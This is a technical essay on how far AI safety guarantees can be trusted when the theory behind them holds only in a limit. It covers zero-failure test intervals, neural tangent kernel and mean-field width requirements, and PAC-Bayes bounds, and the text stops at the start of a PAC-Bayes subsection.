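# Stating Safety Guarantees When the Supporting Theory Holds Only in a Limit or a Bounded Regime

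## What a guarantee says when it holds only in a limit

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will keep some property, such as a failure rate below a stated level, whenever certain conditions hold. The claim can rest on a mathematical proof, measurements, or both. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but it often requires conditions that no real system meets. Some proofs assume neural networks of infinite width (width, written p, is the number of neurons in a layer), unlimited training data, inputs that differ only slightly from a known one, or data that always come from one fixed source. Anyone relying on such a proof has to work out how much of it carries over to a finite system in a changing world, and limit the claim to that.

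An *asymptotic guarantee* is a statement proved for the limit in which some quantity (width, data, training, computing power) grows without bound. Such guarantees are common in machine learning theory, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, made them an initial focus of its alignment team's research agenda in 2025. Taken literally, they are very weak, because changing any finite stretch of a sequence, however long, does not affect its limit. Suppose that a system's error after n training examples is 1, meaning that it is always wrong, for every n up to 10^15, and 0 for every larger n. The error provably converges to 0, but a developer who trained the system on a trillion examples would find it wrong every time. If the error were instead 0 up to 10^15 and 1 afterwards, it would not converge to 0, but the system would work perfectly well in practice.

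Statisticians have long known that a limit theorem guarantees nothing about a particular sample size. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, gives the example of an estimator that returns 42 for every sample smaller than 10^10 and the standard maximum-likelihood estimate otherwise. Under the usual large-sample theory, it is as good as the standard estimate. Geyer also quotes Lucien Le Cam, who himself worked on large-sample theory, writing in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Neither concluded that limits are useless. Geyer holds that large-sample approximations often work, for reasons the proofs do not supply, and that the practical way to check is to simulate the case at hand. For one genetic model, the approximation needed a bias correction with 500 individuals but not with 2,000, and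 no theorem had shown where between those sizes the correction became unnecessary.

### Four kinds of support

The weakest support is a limit theorem with no rate, and sometimes nothing better is possible. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that sees labelled examples and has to find the rule that sorts them into two groups, with almost no restriction on what the rule may be. Some algorithms have an expected error that goes to 0 for every data source that some rule fits perfectly. But for any one algorithm and any schedule for the error to shrink to 0, however slow, there is such a data source on which the algorithm's expected error is above that schedule infinitely often, so nobody can promise in advance how much data will be enough.

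If the learner is restricted to a finite list of candidate rules, we can derive a convergence rate. Suppose it may output any rule on the list that makes no mistake on the n training examples, and let ε be the smallest nonzero true error on the list. Each imperfect rule makes no mistake on the examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that at least one imperfect rule makes no mistake is at most the length of the list times (1 − ε)^n. This bound shrinks exponentially with n, but ε depends on the data source, which is unknown. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.04 if ε is 0.01 and 905 if ε is 0.0001. In the second case, it stays above 1 until about 69,000 examples.

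This is a rate with unknown constants, so strictly it gives no more information about the error at a given n than bare convergence does. Even the made-up error sequence above has a 1/n rate, because it never exceeds 10^15/n. The rate does rule out arbitrarily slow decay, and it gives someone who has measured the error at several sizes a curve to fit.

A *finite bound* has every constant filled in, so anyone can compute it for an actual system. The inequality for the finite list becomes one if we replace the unknown smallest error with a tolerance ε that the user picks, say 1 percent. The chance that the learner ends up with a rule whose error is 1 percent or more is then at most 1,000 × 0.99^1000, or about 4 percent. This figure is the same for every data source, provided that some rule on the list is perfect and the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning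 that each is drawn separately from the same distribution.

An empirical model tested over a stated range involves no proof. Engineers compare its predictions with experimental results and record the conditions. In a discussion published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, a speaker explains that calling a model validated means someone has assessed its accuracy for the conditions in the experimental data, not that the model is good. The definition in the US National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* adds that the real quantity has to lie within some tolerance of the prediction, and that the model's intended use sets the tolerance. Such a model gives the most information about a real system because the measurements come from one, including whatever a theorist would have left out. It is also less certain than a proof, because the user has to interpolate between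 the tested points and guess beyond them.

The *validity domain* of a theory, model or guarantee is the set of conditions under which proof or testing has shown that it holds. Its *application domain* is the set of conditions in which people use it. If the application domain extends beyond the validity domain, people are using it in conditions where neither proof nor testing has shown that it holds.

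### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a system passes all of 1,000 independent tests. What can its developer claim about the failure rate r, the share of all such uses in which the system would fail?

The usual textbook method rests on the central limit theorem, which says that the distribution of the average of n i.i.d. results approaches a normal distribution as n grows. The method gives a 95 percent interval of the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated as the square root of (observed rate) × (1 − observed rate)/n. If the observed rate is 0, the standard error is also 0 and the interval is 0 ± 0, which, taken at face value, means the developer has established that the system never fails.

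That is absurd, but the developer can get a sensible answer without the normal distribution. If the failure rate is r, the chance of 1,000 passes in a row is (1 − r)^1000. This equals 0.05 when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. At any higher failure rate, 1,000 straight passes would have less than a 5 percent chance. The exact one-sided 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 0.003, so the test results are compatible with as many as 3,000 failures in a million uses. For n tests without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by Hanley. By the same rule, a developer who wants to claim fewer than one failure in a million uses needs about three million tests without a failure.

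The theorem behind 0 ± 0 is still correct. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) states it for any fixed r strictly between 0 and 1: the probability that the interval contains r tends to 95 percent as n grows. But if n is fixed and r shrinks, that probability tends to 0. A developer with 1,000 tests and a fairly reliable system is in this second situation. If r is 0.001, there is a 37 percent chance that a run will be clean, and every clean run produces the interval 0 ± 0, which does not contain r. The supposed 95 percent interval therefore contains r at most 63 percent of the time. The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one, so after a clean run it gives zero when the real standard error is about 0.001.

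How far 1,000 tests are from the limit depends on r, as a bound for finite n shows. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev, 2018) proves that, for pass/fail tests, the normal approximation to the probability of seeing fewer than any given number of failures is off by at most 0.40996 × (r² + (1 − r)²)/√(r(1 − r)n). For n = 1,000, the bound is as follows.

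| True failure rate r | Expected failures | Chance of a clean run | Largest possible error of the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | practically 0 | 0.013 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 5% | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 37% | 0.41 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.30 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the last entry is a *vacuous bound*, one that is true but rules nothing out. For small r the bound is close to 0.41/√(nr), where nr is the expected number of failures. Here 1/√(nr) is an *expansion parameter*, a small number whose powers measure the error of an approximation. The approximation fails as this number nears one, which happens as the expected number of failures drops towards one. Getting the bound down to 0.01 takes about 1,700 tests when r is 0.5 and about 17 million when r is 0.0001.

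More tests do not steadily improve the interval's coverage, the probability that it contains the true rate. For r = 0.005, Brown and colleagues computed coverage of 0.945 at n = 591 and 0.792 at n = 592. A run with exactly one failure, which has a 15 percent chance, gives an interval that reaches up to about 2.96/n. That upper limit is slightly above 0.005 at 591 tests and slightly below it at 592, so coverage drops because the interval from such a run no longer contains the true rate. Some textbooks advise using the interval only if nr and n(1 − r) are both at least 5. Nobody can check that without knowing r, and Brown and colleagues show that under this rule the worst-case coverage ends up no higher than 87.5 percent, however large n becomes.

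AI developers meet the same fault when they put error bars on test scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that some large-sample intervals for a 20-question tool-use benchmark had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100 percent. In their simulations, nominal 95 percent intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. The exact method for pass/fail data is generally *conservative*, meaning that it errs on the safe side, here by giving wider intervals than necessary. They also consider the normal interval adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but that advice does not apply to rare failures. Their simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to either end. A system that fails once in 100,000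 uses has about a 90 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, in which case the normal interval for its failure rate will again be 0 ± 0.

### Three ways for a correct theorem to miss the system

The 0 ± 0 result came from a system too far from the limit. The mathematics of the same normal approximation gives a more extreme case, a guarantee that takes effect only at a sample size no dataset will ever reach. For i.i.d. data of any kind, the error of the approximation is at most C × β/√n, where n is the sample size and β grows as the data become more lopsided or prone to extreme values. Esseen showed in 1956 that C cannot be smaller than about 0.4097. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that this value is enough once n reaches 2⌈exp(10^17)⌉, a number with some 43 quadrillion digits. Shevtsova had already proved the inequality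 for every n with C = 0.469, so a practitioner should use that constant even though it is 14 percent larger.

The constant 0.4097 may still hold for ordinary samples, because meeting the threshold is sufficient for the result but has not been shown to be necessary. He and Cheng did not try to find the smallest threshold that works. Whether the constant holds at every n is an open problem in general, but Schulz proved in 2016 that it does for pass/fail data. Similarly, a developer whose system falls outside a theorem's conditions can no longer rely on the proof, but the system may still have the property, and measurement may settle whether it does.

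A bound can also apply at the system's actual size and be vacuous there, as in the last row of the table. This is the easiest of the three problems to catch because it takes only arithmetic, but someone has to do the calculation and publish the result with the formula. A vacuous bound is not evidence against the system either, since a bound of 1.30 is compatible with both an excellent approximation and a terrible one.

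A false assumption is the hardest problem to notice, because it doesn't show up in the theorem or the arithmetic. For example, the exact upper limit of 0.003 holds at every n, but only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests are really ten questions, each reworded a hundred ways, and the system always gets all the rewordings of a question right or all of them wrong. The developer then has ten independent results, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. Real benchmarks are rarely this bad, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that they often include several questions about one passage of text, and that a system will do better on some passages than others. In their simulations of such clustered questions, even large-sample intervals with a standard correction for clustering were inaccurate when there was little data.

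Even independent tests must resemble the system's actual use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to establish a guarantee and the data the system meets in use. If users ask harder questions than the testers did, the figure of 0.003 applies only to the testers' questions, and a million more tests of the same kind would only make it more precise for those questions.

Evidence on these points has to come from outside the theorem. It belongs in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. UK AISI wants developers to build safety cases for advanced AI. It defines them relative to a particular training or deployment context and expects the argument to combine mathematics, experiments, and facts about how people will use the system. For the thousand clean tests, the mathematical part is one line long.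 The rest of the argument would have to show how the testers chose their questions, why one result did not predict the next, and why users can be expected to ask similar questions.

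## Wide neural networks: two infinite-width theories and the networks people train

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures its error on the training data. The loss usually has many valleys, and nobody can say in advance which one training will reach. Theorists can say more by letting the width p go to infinity, in one of two ways. In neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, the weights of a very wide network hardly move from their random starting values, and the network behaves like a linear model. In mean-field theory, the weights move far from those values and the network learns features, meaning internal representations suited to its data. Both theories consist of correct theorems about the same architecture. Before relying on either, a developer has to check whether the actual network is close to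 the limit that theory describes.

### Why a nearly constant kernel makes training predictable

A network with one hidden layer of p neurons computes f(x) = (1/√p) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), where w_j and b_j are the input weights and bias of neuron j, a_j is its output weight, and σ is a fixed activation function such as tanh. The training data are n inputs x_1, …, x_n with targets y_1, …, y_n. The residual r is the list of the n errors f(x_i) − y_i, and the loss is half the sum of their squares. To simplify the mathematics, theorists study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

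Under gradient flow, the trainable weights move with velocity −Σ_b r_b ∇f(x_b), where ∇f(x_b) is the gradient of the output at x_b with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the output at x_a then changes at the rate −Σ_b r_b ∇f(x_a)·∇f(x_b). Writing K for the n × n matrix with entries K_ab = ∇f(x_a)·∇f(x_b), we get the residual equation

r′ = −K r.

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry K_ab measures how much a small training step on point b shifts the output at point a. The equation is exact at every width, but it is usually impossible to solve because K depends on the weights, so it changes during training.

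If K were constant, each component of the error would shrink exponentially at its own fixed rate, but a nearly constant K is enough for a guarantee. The squared length of the residual, ‖r‖², changes at the rate −2 r·Kr, which is at most −2λ‖r‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K (the least factor by which K stretches any vector). Suppose λ starts at ρ or more and K stays within ρ/2 of its initial value, in a norm that bounds the change in its eigenvalues. Then λ never falls below ρ/2, so ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖r(0)‖² e^(−ρt), and the training error goes to zero even though the loss is not convex.

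When the network is wide, K stays nearly constant during training. K is an average of p contributions, one per neuron, so it starts close to a fixed matrix whatever the random initial weights are. The gradient for each neuron contains a factor 1/√p, so each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√p over training. This changes the output by order (1/√p) × (1/√p) = 1/p, and p such changes add up to order 1, which is enough to fit the data. K barely changes because it is an average over neurons that have hardly moved. Theorists call this *lazy training*.

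Proofs must avoid a circular argument, because the weights stay near their initial values only if the error shrinks quickly, the error shrinks quickly only if K is stable, and K is stable only if the weights stay near their initial values. They do this by considering the first time a neuron moves too far. Let r be a distance within which the neurons can move without shifting K by more than ρ/2. Suppose some neuron eventually moves that far. Until the first time this happens, K is stable, so the error decays exponentially and the neuron moves a total distance of at most order 1/(ρ√p). If p is large enough, this distance is less than r, which is a contradiction, so no neuron ever moves as far as r.

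A developer can measure a finished network's training error directly, so a guarantee about it has limited use. A constant kernel also determines the network's outputs on new inputs. If the network starts with output zero everywhere and trains to convergence, its output at a new input x is k(x)·K⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training points. This can be computed without training the network. The formula holds only if the kernel stays constant during training, and a positive smallest eigenvalue does not guarantee that.

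### A machine-checked theorem and the widths it needs

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the training argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In the resulting theorem, the user picks a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights, gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2). Here λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, the matrix that K approaches at initialization as p grows. Zhu also lists every condition and evaluates the width requirements for tanh networks with δ = 0.01.

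| Condition | Status | How restrictive it is |
|---|---|---|
| λ₀ > 0 for the given inputs | Assumption | Usual in this literature, but some initialisations violate it |
| Smooth, bounded activation | Assumption, with a Lean proof for tanh | Excludes ReLU, the activation max(0, z) |
| Fixed biases, squared loss, 1/√p scaling, bounded inputs | Assumption | The developer can arrange these |
| Neurons in pairs with output weights +1 and −1 | Assumption | Makes the initial output zero |
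| Width for the concentration step (K starts near its limit) | Assumption with explicit formula | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ neurons for 16 training points, 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ for 32 |
| Width for the drift step (K stays near its start) | Assumption with explicit formula | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training points, 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 |
| Stable kernel, small weight movement, existence of the flow | Lean proof from the other conditions | None |

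For 16 training points, with inputs of length at most 1 and targets of typical size 1, the drift condition in the Lean code simplifies to √p > 172,032/λ₀². If λ₀ is 0.05, which is within the range Zhu estimated numerically, p must exceed 4.7 × 10¹⁵. With eight inputs per neuron, the network would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ trainable weights.

This is a finite bound, but its validity domain contains no network that anybody trains, as Zhu says in the paper. The widths are only sufficient conditions, and there are good reasons to think that much smaller networks also converge. For the concentration step, Zhu tried a known, sharper estimate of the random variation in K. At the accuracy that the 16-point example requires, this reduced the estimated width for the step from 33–61 million neurons to 0.55–1.4 million, but the sharper estimate is not yet part of the full theorem. The drift condition also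 looks loose. It adds up the neurons' effects on K as if none of them cancelled, so its bound on the change in K shrinks only as 1/√p, whereas other proofs for networks of fixed depth give a bound that shrinks as 1/p.

Much of a width requirement can come from the method of proof, as earlier proofs show. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Noy, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists the widths that successive theorems required for n examples and L layers. One 2019 proof required a width of order n²⁴L¹² and another n⁸L¹². Under the smaller requirement, a network with 1,001 layers would need about 10¹⁷² parameters to learn ImageNet, a standard image collection, when the largest network reported at the time had about 10¹¹. Noy and colleagues reduced the order to n²L for a variant in which a separate random network fixes in advance which neurons are active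 on each example. For a million examples, the n² factor alone is still 10¹². They also found that networks with a lower order of width failed to reach zero loss on one synthetic problem, so n²L may be close to what that problem needs.

Computer checking shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a given network satisfies them. The version of the paper that Zhu first submitted assumed the bound on weight movement, which left out the circular part of the argument. It also gave λ₀ values of 0.16–0.21 for the 16-point example, but these were for a clipped ReLU activation that the theorem excludes. For tanh the range is 0.048–0.066. Because the drift width grows as 1/λ₀⁴, the wrong range would have made that width about a hundred times too small. Lean could not detect this error because the λ₀ values came from a calculation outside the proof.

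### The mean-field limit: neurons as a moving distribution

Mean-field theory divides the sum over neurons by p instead of √p, so the output is the average of the neurons' contributions. Reordering the neurons does not change this average, so the distribution of their weights is enough to describe the network. As p grows, this distribution becomes smooth and changes during training according to a differential equation.

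Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, bounded the difference between this equation and ordinary training. They considered stochastic gradient descent with small steps of size ε, where every step uses a fresh example. Let T be the training time, the number of steps times ε, and D the number of weights per neuron. With probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the expected loss on new data differs from the mean-field prediction throughout training by at most

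C e^(CT) × √max(1/p, ε) × (√(D + log(p/ε)) + z).

In the limit, the network has infinitely many neurons and the training steps are infinitely small. Training uses each example only once, so continuing indefinitely would also require unlimited data. The theorem gives a rate but no value for the constant C, which depends on how smooth and bounded the activation is.

For small steps, the bound is roughly e^(CT)√(D/p). Keeping it fixed while T increases by 1 takes e^(2C) times as many neurons. If C were 1, training until T = 10 instead of T = 5 would take about 22,000 times as many. Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve on this exponential dependence in general, because their conditions allow unstable training, in which small differences between a finite and an infinite network grow exponentially.

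Closeness to the limit is useful only if training works well in the limit. The loss is convex as a function of the distribution of neurons, but the neurons cannot jump from one place to another, so the distribution can still get stuck. Mei and colleagues proved that adding noise and a penalty on large weights prevents this, and that the loss then comes close to its regularised minimum in a time that does not depend on p. Their proof suggests that this time can be exponential in D. The sufficient width is exponential in the time, so it would then be doubly exponential in D.

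Without noise, the theory can also predict failure. In one experiment, a network of 800 neurons with an unusual activation function had to separate two clouds of points in 320 dimensions. The network ended with a low loss from one size of random initial weights and a high loss from another, and the equation tracked both runs. The network was evidently close enough to its limit, although the theorem could not have shown this without a value for C.

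Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that without noise, if the distribution of neurons converges, it converges to a global minimum. The loss then approaches its lowest possible value as width and training time both go to infinity. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and continuous time, and it requires the initial weights to form a barrier in weight space that any continuous path between two given regions must cross. A finite set of points cannot form such a barrier, so no finite network satisfies this condition. The proof does not show that the distribution converges, and Chizat and Bach could not rule out non-convergence under interesting assumptions. They call the result non-quantitative.

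Their experiments are more encouraging. When four neurons generated the target function, a network of five neurons failed to learn it, but networks of 10 and 100 succeeded. On several synthetic problems, slightly more neurons than the minimum were enough. So the limit described networks far smaller than any the proof covers well, at least on problems whose solutions the experimenters had built.

### Newer bounds on the finite-width error

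Much of the later work tries to improve how the error depends on width and training time. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) used a finer analysis to improve the dependence on the number of neurons. Later, *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) replaced the exponential growth over training time with polynomial growth for some problems. The paper applies this result to targets that depend on only one direction in a d-dimensional input space, where the direction is hard to find and training takes a time of order d² or more. With d = 100, that is around 10,000 time units, and the factor e^T then has over 4,300 digits. Under the new bound, a width and a number of examples polynomial in d are enough.

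In return, the proof needs extra conditions. The loss must be strongly convex around each neuron of the target function, and disturbing one neuron must have little effect on the others on average. Glasgow and colleagues do not believe all of their conditions are necessary.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a bound that holds for all training times. It requires the integral over all time of the square root of the infinitely wide network's loss to be finite, which roughly means that the loss must fall faster than 1/t². If the loss falls as t^(−c), the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs is at most a polynomial in d times p^(−min(1, c/6)). With c just above 2, a tenfold smaller bound takes almost a thousand times the width, but with c at 6 or more it takes only ten times. The bound still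 contains an exponential of that integral, so a slow start to learning can require a much wider network.

The result also takes the limits in the order that matters in practice, where a developer fixes the width and then trains for as long as necessary. An earlier result for noiseless training took the width to infinity before the time. But the condition on the loss must hold over infinite time for a network that nobody can train. Glasgow and Bruna tested the condition numerically on synthetic examples and found that the loss often fell fast enough when the target was sufficiently smooth.

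### One network, two limits

The two theories disagree because they put different scaling factors in front of the sum over neurons. With a factor of 1/√p, the neurons can fit the data by moving a distance of order 1/√p. With 1/p, the same movements would change the output by only order 1/√p, so the neurons have to move much further and end up with different features. The learning rate has to match the scaling factor. Mei and colleagues leave the factor 1/p out of the gradient in their update rule, which is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by p.

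A real network has one width and one scaling factor, so it belongs to both families. Suppose it has p = 1,000 neurons and a factor of 0.0316, which equals both 1/√p and 31.6/p. If the developer widens the network to a million neurons, the factor becomes 0.001 under the first rule and 0.0000316 under the second. With suitable learning rates, repeated widening leads to a fixed kernel under the first rule and a moving distribution under the second. Neither limit theorem establishes which description better fits the original 1,000-neuron network, since that depends on how far the network is from each limit.

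The choice affects the network's predictions on new data. When the target depends on only one direction, a mean-field network can turn its neurons towards that direction, while a lazy network roughly keeps the random directions it started with. Glasgow and colleagues note that lazy training often needs more data as a result. A prediction about generalisation that is correct for one limit can therefore be wrong for the other, even if both networks fit their training data perfectly.

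### Comparing finite networks with the kernel limit

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The kernel was more accurate than the finite fully connected network, which had three layers of 2,048 neurons. Averaging several finite networks closed the gap, so most of it came from random variation between initialisations. Finite convolutional networks that average over image positions before the output were more accurate than their kernels. A developer using the kernel's accuracy to predict the finite network's would therefore have overestimated it for the fully connected networks and underestimated it for these convolutional ones.

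Lee and colleagues found that large learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) can make even wide networks behave differently from the kernel. Lazy training requires the weights to stay near their starting values, but weight decay pulls them towards zero. Both techniques are common because they often improve accuracy, so a network that meets the width condition can still leave the validity domain when someone tunes its training.

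Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured how much the kernel changed during training. They trained networks 256 neurons wide on 128 handwritten digits and varied the depth and the size of the initial weights. If the initial weights are small, gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers (the ordered phase). The kernel changed little at any depth in this phase, as the theory predicts, but most networks with 20 layers failed to reach a low training loss, so a developer would have discarded them. If the initial weights are large, gradients grow as they pass back (the chaotic phase). Deeper networks were easier to train in this phase, but their kernels changed a great deal.

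Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks meet a condition that ensures fast convergence for a particular optimiser. The condition requires the gradients of the outputs to stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the initial weights. They first tested a network with one hidden layer on 16 data points, a setting in which theory guarantees the condition at sufficient width. The network still violated it at widths up to ten million. The theory predicts that the variation in the gradients shrinks only as the width to the power −1/6, so a tenfold reduction requires a million times the width. In a ten-layer image network, the violation was larger by orders of magnitude and grew with the amount of data.

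The condition is only sufficient, so the optimiser may still converge quickly. Wenger and colleagues also studied NTK-based methods for estimating a network's uncertainty and limiting how much it forgets when learning new tasks. The theory's assumptions did not lead to predictable behaviour or better algorithms in either case. An NTK formula may therefore be unreliable for deciding when a system is too unsure to act.

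None of this shows that large models follow the mean-field limit instead. Wenger and colleagues tested only networks with the NTK scaling, not alternatives such as the μ-parametrisation, a set of scaling rules that preserves more feature learning at infinite width. Glasgow and Bruna describe their one-hidden-layer model as "far from the bleeding edge of modern architectures". They mention related work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but there the particles are the tokens of the input text. The length of the text therefore goes to infinity, and such a theorem gives no information about width.

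### Depth divided by width

The usual NTK limit keeps the number of layers L fixed while p grows, so L/p goes to zero. It therefore describes networks that are much wider than they are deep. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, let depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio. They studied the kernel value K(x, x) for a single input in fully connected ReLU networks. In the standard limit this value is the same for every random initialisation. In the chaotic phase, writing u for L/p, they proved that the mean of its square divided by the square of its mean tends to

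e^(5u)/(2u) × (1 − (1 − e^(−4u))/(4u)).

A ratio of 1 would mean no random variation. For a 100-layer network, the table shows the standard deviation of K(x, x) as a share of its mean, calculated from the formula.

| Width p | L/p | Standard deviation of K(x, x) relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 240% |
| 100 | 1 | 740% |

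For small L/p, the formula is approximately 1 + (11/3)(L/p), so L/p is an expansion parameter, like 1/√(nr) in the example of the thousand tests or the energy ratios that particle physicists use. At a width of 1,000, a network with 100 layers has a ratio of 0.1, and its kernel is so random that the infinite-width value is a poor estimate of any single network's kernel. With three layers, the ratio would be 0.003.

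The formula is itself a limit, because it assumes that depth and width are both large. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that it agreed well with simulations of finite networks at widths of 100, 200 and 500, provided the networks were sufficiently deep and wide. The formula also depends on the initial weights. Practitioners often start at the border between the ordered and chaotic phases because signals travel furthest there. At this border, the variation still grows exponentially with L/p, though more slowly unless the input dimension is small compared with the width. In the ordered phase, the variation goes to zero at any L/p.

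The kernel's change during training follows a similar pattern. In the limit of large depth and width, the expected relative change in K(x, x) after a single step of gradient descent goes to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. Hanin and Nica showed earlier that it is exponential in L/p at the border between the phases. These results are all for fully connected networks, so a developer who uses other kinds of layers cannot assume the same constants apply.

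### Testing which regime a network is in

A direct test of lazy training is to compute the kernel on a fixed sample of inputs before and after training and report the relative change, ‖K_t − K_0‖/‖K_0‖. Seleznova and Kutyniok used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, in their 2020 experiments. A value near 1 or above rules out lazy training. A small value is harder to interpret because a network that has learned almost nothing will also have an almost unchanged kernel, so any report should include the training loss as well.

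How little the kernel K must change depends on the claim. The proof of exponential decay allows K to change by at most half of its smallest initial eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is 0.05 and K_0 has a Frobenius norm of 5, the largest allowed change is 0.025, or 0.5 percent of the norm. A developer who measured a 5 percent change might reasonably call the kernel nearly constant, but the measurement would not show that the proof applies.

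The other test is to train the same architecture at several widths, with several random initialisations at each. If the relative kernel change is 0.4 at width 256, 0.1 at 1,024 and 0.025 at 4,096, it is falling as 1/p, as we would expect from lazy training at fixed depth. If it stays near 0.4 as the width grows, while the outputs of different networks on held-out inputs come closer together, the networks are approaching a limit in which they learn features. If the outputs keep changing with width, neither limit describes networks of these sizes well.

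Such a sweep has to use the real scaling rule, learning rate and weight decay, since changing any of them can change the regime. It also has to run for the full training time, because two networks that agree early on can diverge later, as the factor e^(CT) indicates. Even then, extrapolating to larger widths is risky. Lee and colleagues found one type of convolutional network whose accuracy peaked at an intermediate width, so extrapolating from a sweep that stopped there would have wrongly predicted further gains. Both tests also cover only the inputs in the sample, so run-time monitors are needed to detect unfamiliar inputs once the system is in use.

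Zhu's theorem applies to two-layer tanh networks with fixed biases and paired initial weights, trained by gradient flow. For a given set of 32 points with inputs and targets of the stated size, it shows that the network will fit them with probability at least 99 percent if λ₀ is at least 0.054 and the network has at least 6 × 10¹⁶ neurons. The claim that "wide networks provably converge" is therefore too broad. For a network of ordinary size, a developer could instead make an empirical claim about widths from 256 to 4,096, reporting the kernel change and the differences in held-out outputs at those widths, together with the training recipe.

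## PAC-Bayes bounds: true at every sample size, but often empty and tied to one distribution

The theorems about wide networks need widths that nobody builds, but PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") hold at every width and sample size. They put an upper limit on a model's error rate on new data, and anyone who has the model and its training data can compute them. However, the limit is often above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. When it is lower, it applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, and often to a compressed copy of the model instead of the one people use.

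### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

A model's error rate on its training data is usually lower than its error rate on new data, because the model was chosen for doing well on the training examples. The size of the correction should depend on how many models the developer was choosing from.

Suppose that the developer can list every possible model and, before looking at the data, gives each model h a *prior* probability P(h). For any single model, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the error rate on n i.i.d. examples is too low by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δP(h), where δ is a small failure probability, and solving for t gives each model its own margin:

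t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The prior probabilities add up to at most 1, so the chance that any model on the list exceeds its margin is at most δ. The developer can therefore train on the data, keep whichever model works best, and add that model's margin to its training error. Models with higher prior probabilities have smaller margins.

In the general version, the developer sees the data and then chooses a *posterior* Q, which is a probability distribution over models, instead of a single model. Despite the names, P need not be anyone's real belief and Q need not follow Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models that have low probability under P. If Q puts all its weight on one listed model, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the margin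 above.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard form, which McAllester published in 2003 and Maurer tightened in 2004. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

true risk ≤ empirical risk + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

Both risks are average losses for a model drawn at random from Q, the first on new data and the second on the training data.

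This bound requires i.i.d. examples, a bounded loss, and a prior that does not depend on the examples. The usual training loss for language models has no upper limit, so researchers either cap it or bound the error rate instead.

Whether the bound is useful depends mostly on the KL divergence. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a KL divergence of 10,000 gives a gap of 0.29 between training error and certified error. A KL divergence of 200,000 gives a gap of 1.29, which is vacuous. Random guessing between two classes has an error of 0.5, so even a model with no training errors needs a KL divergence below about n/2 for the bound to beat guessing. This means describing the model in fewer than about 0.7 bits per training example. A model with a billion weights stored at 16 bits each would need over 20 billion examples.

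### Random mixtures and compressed copies

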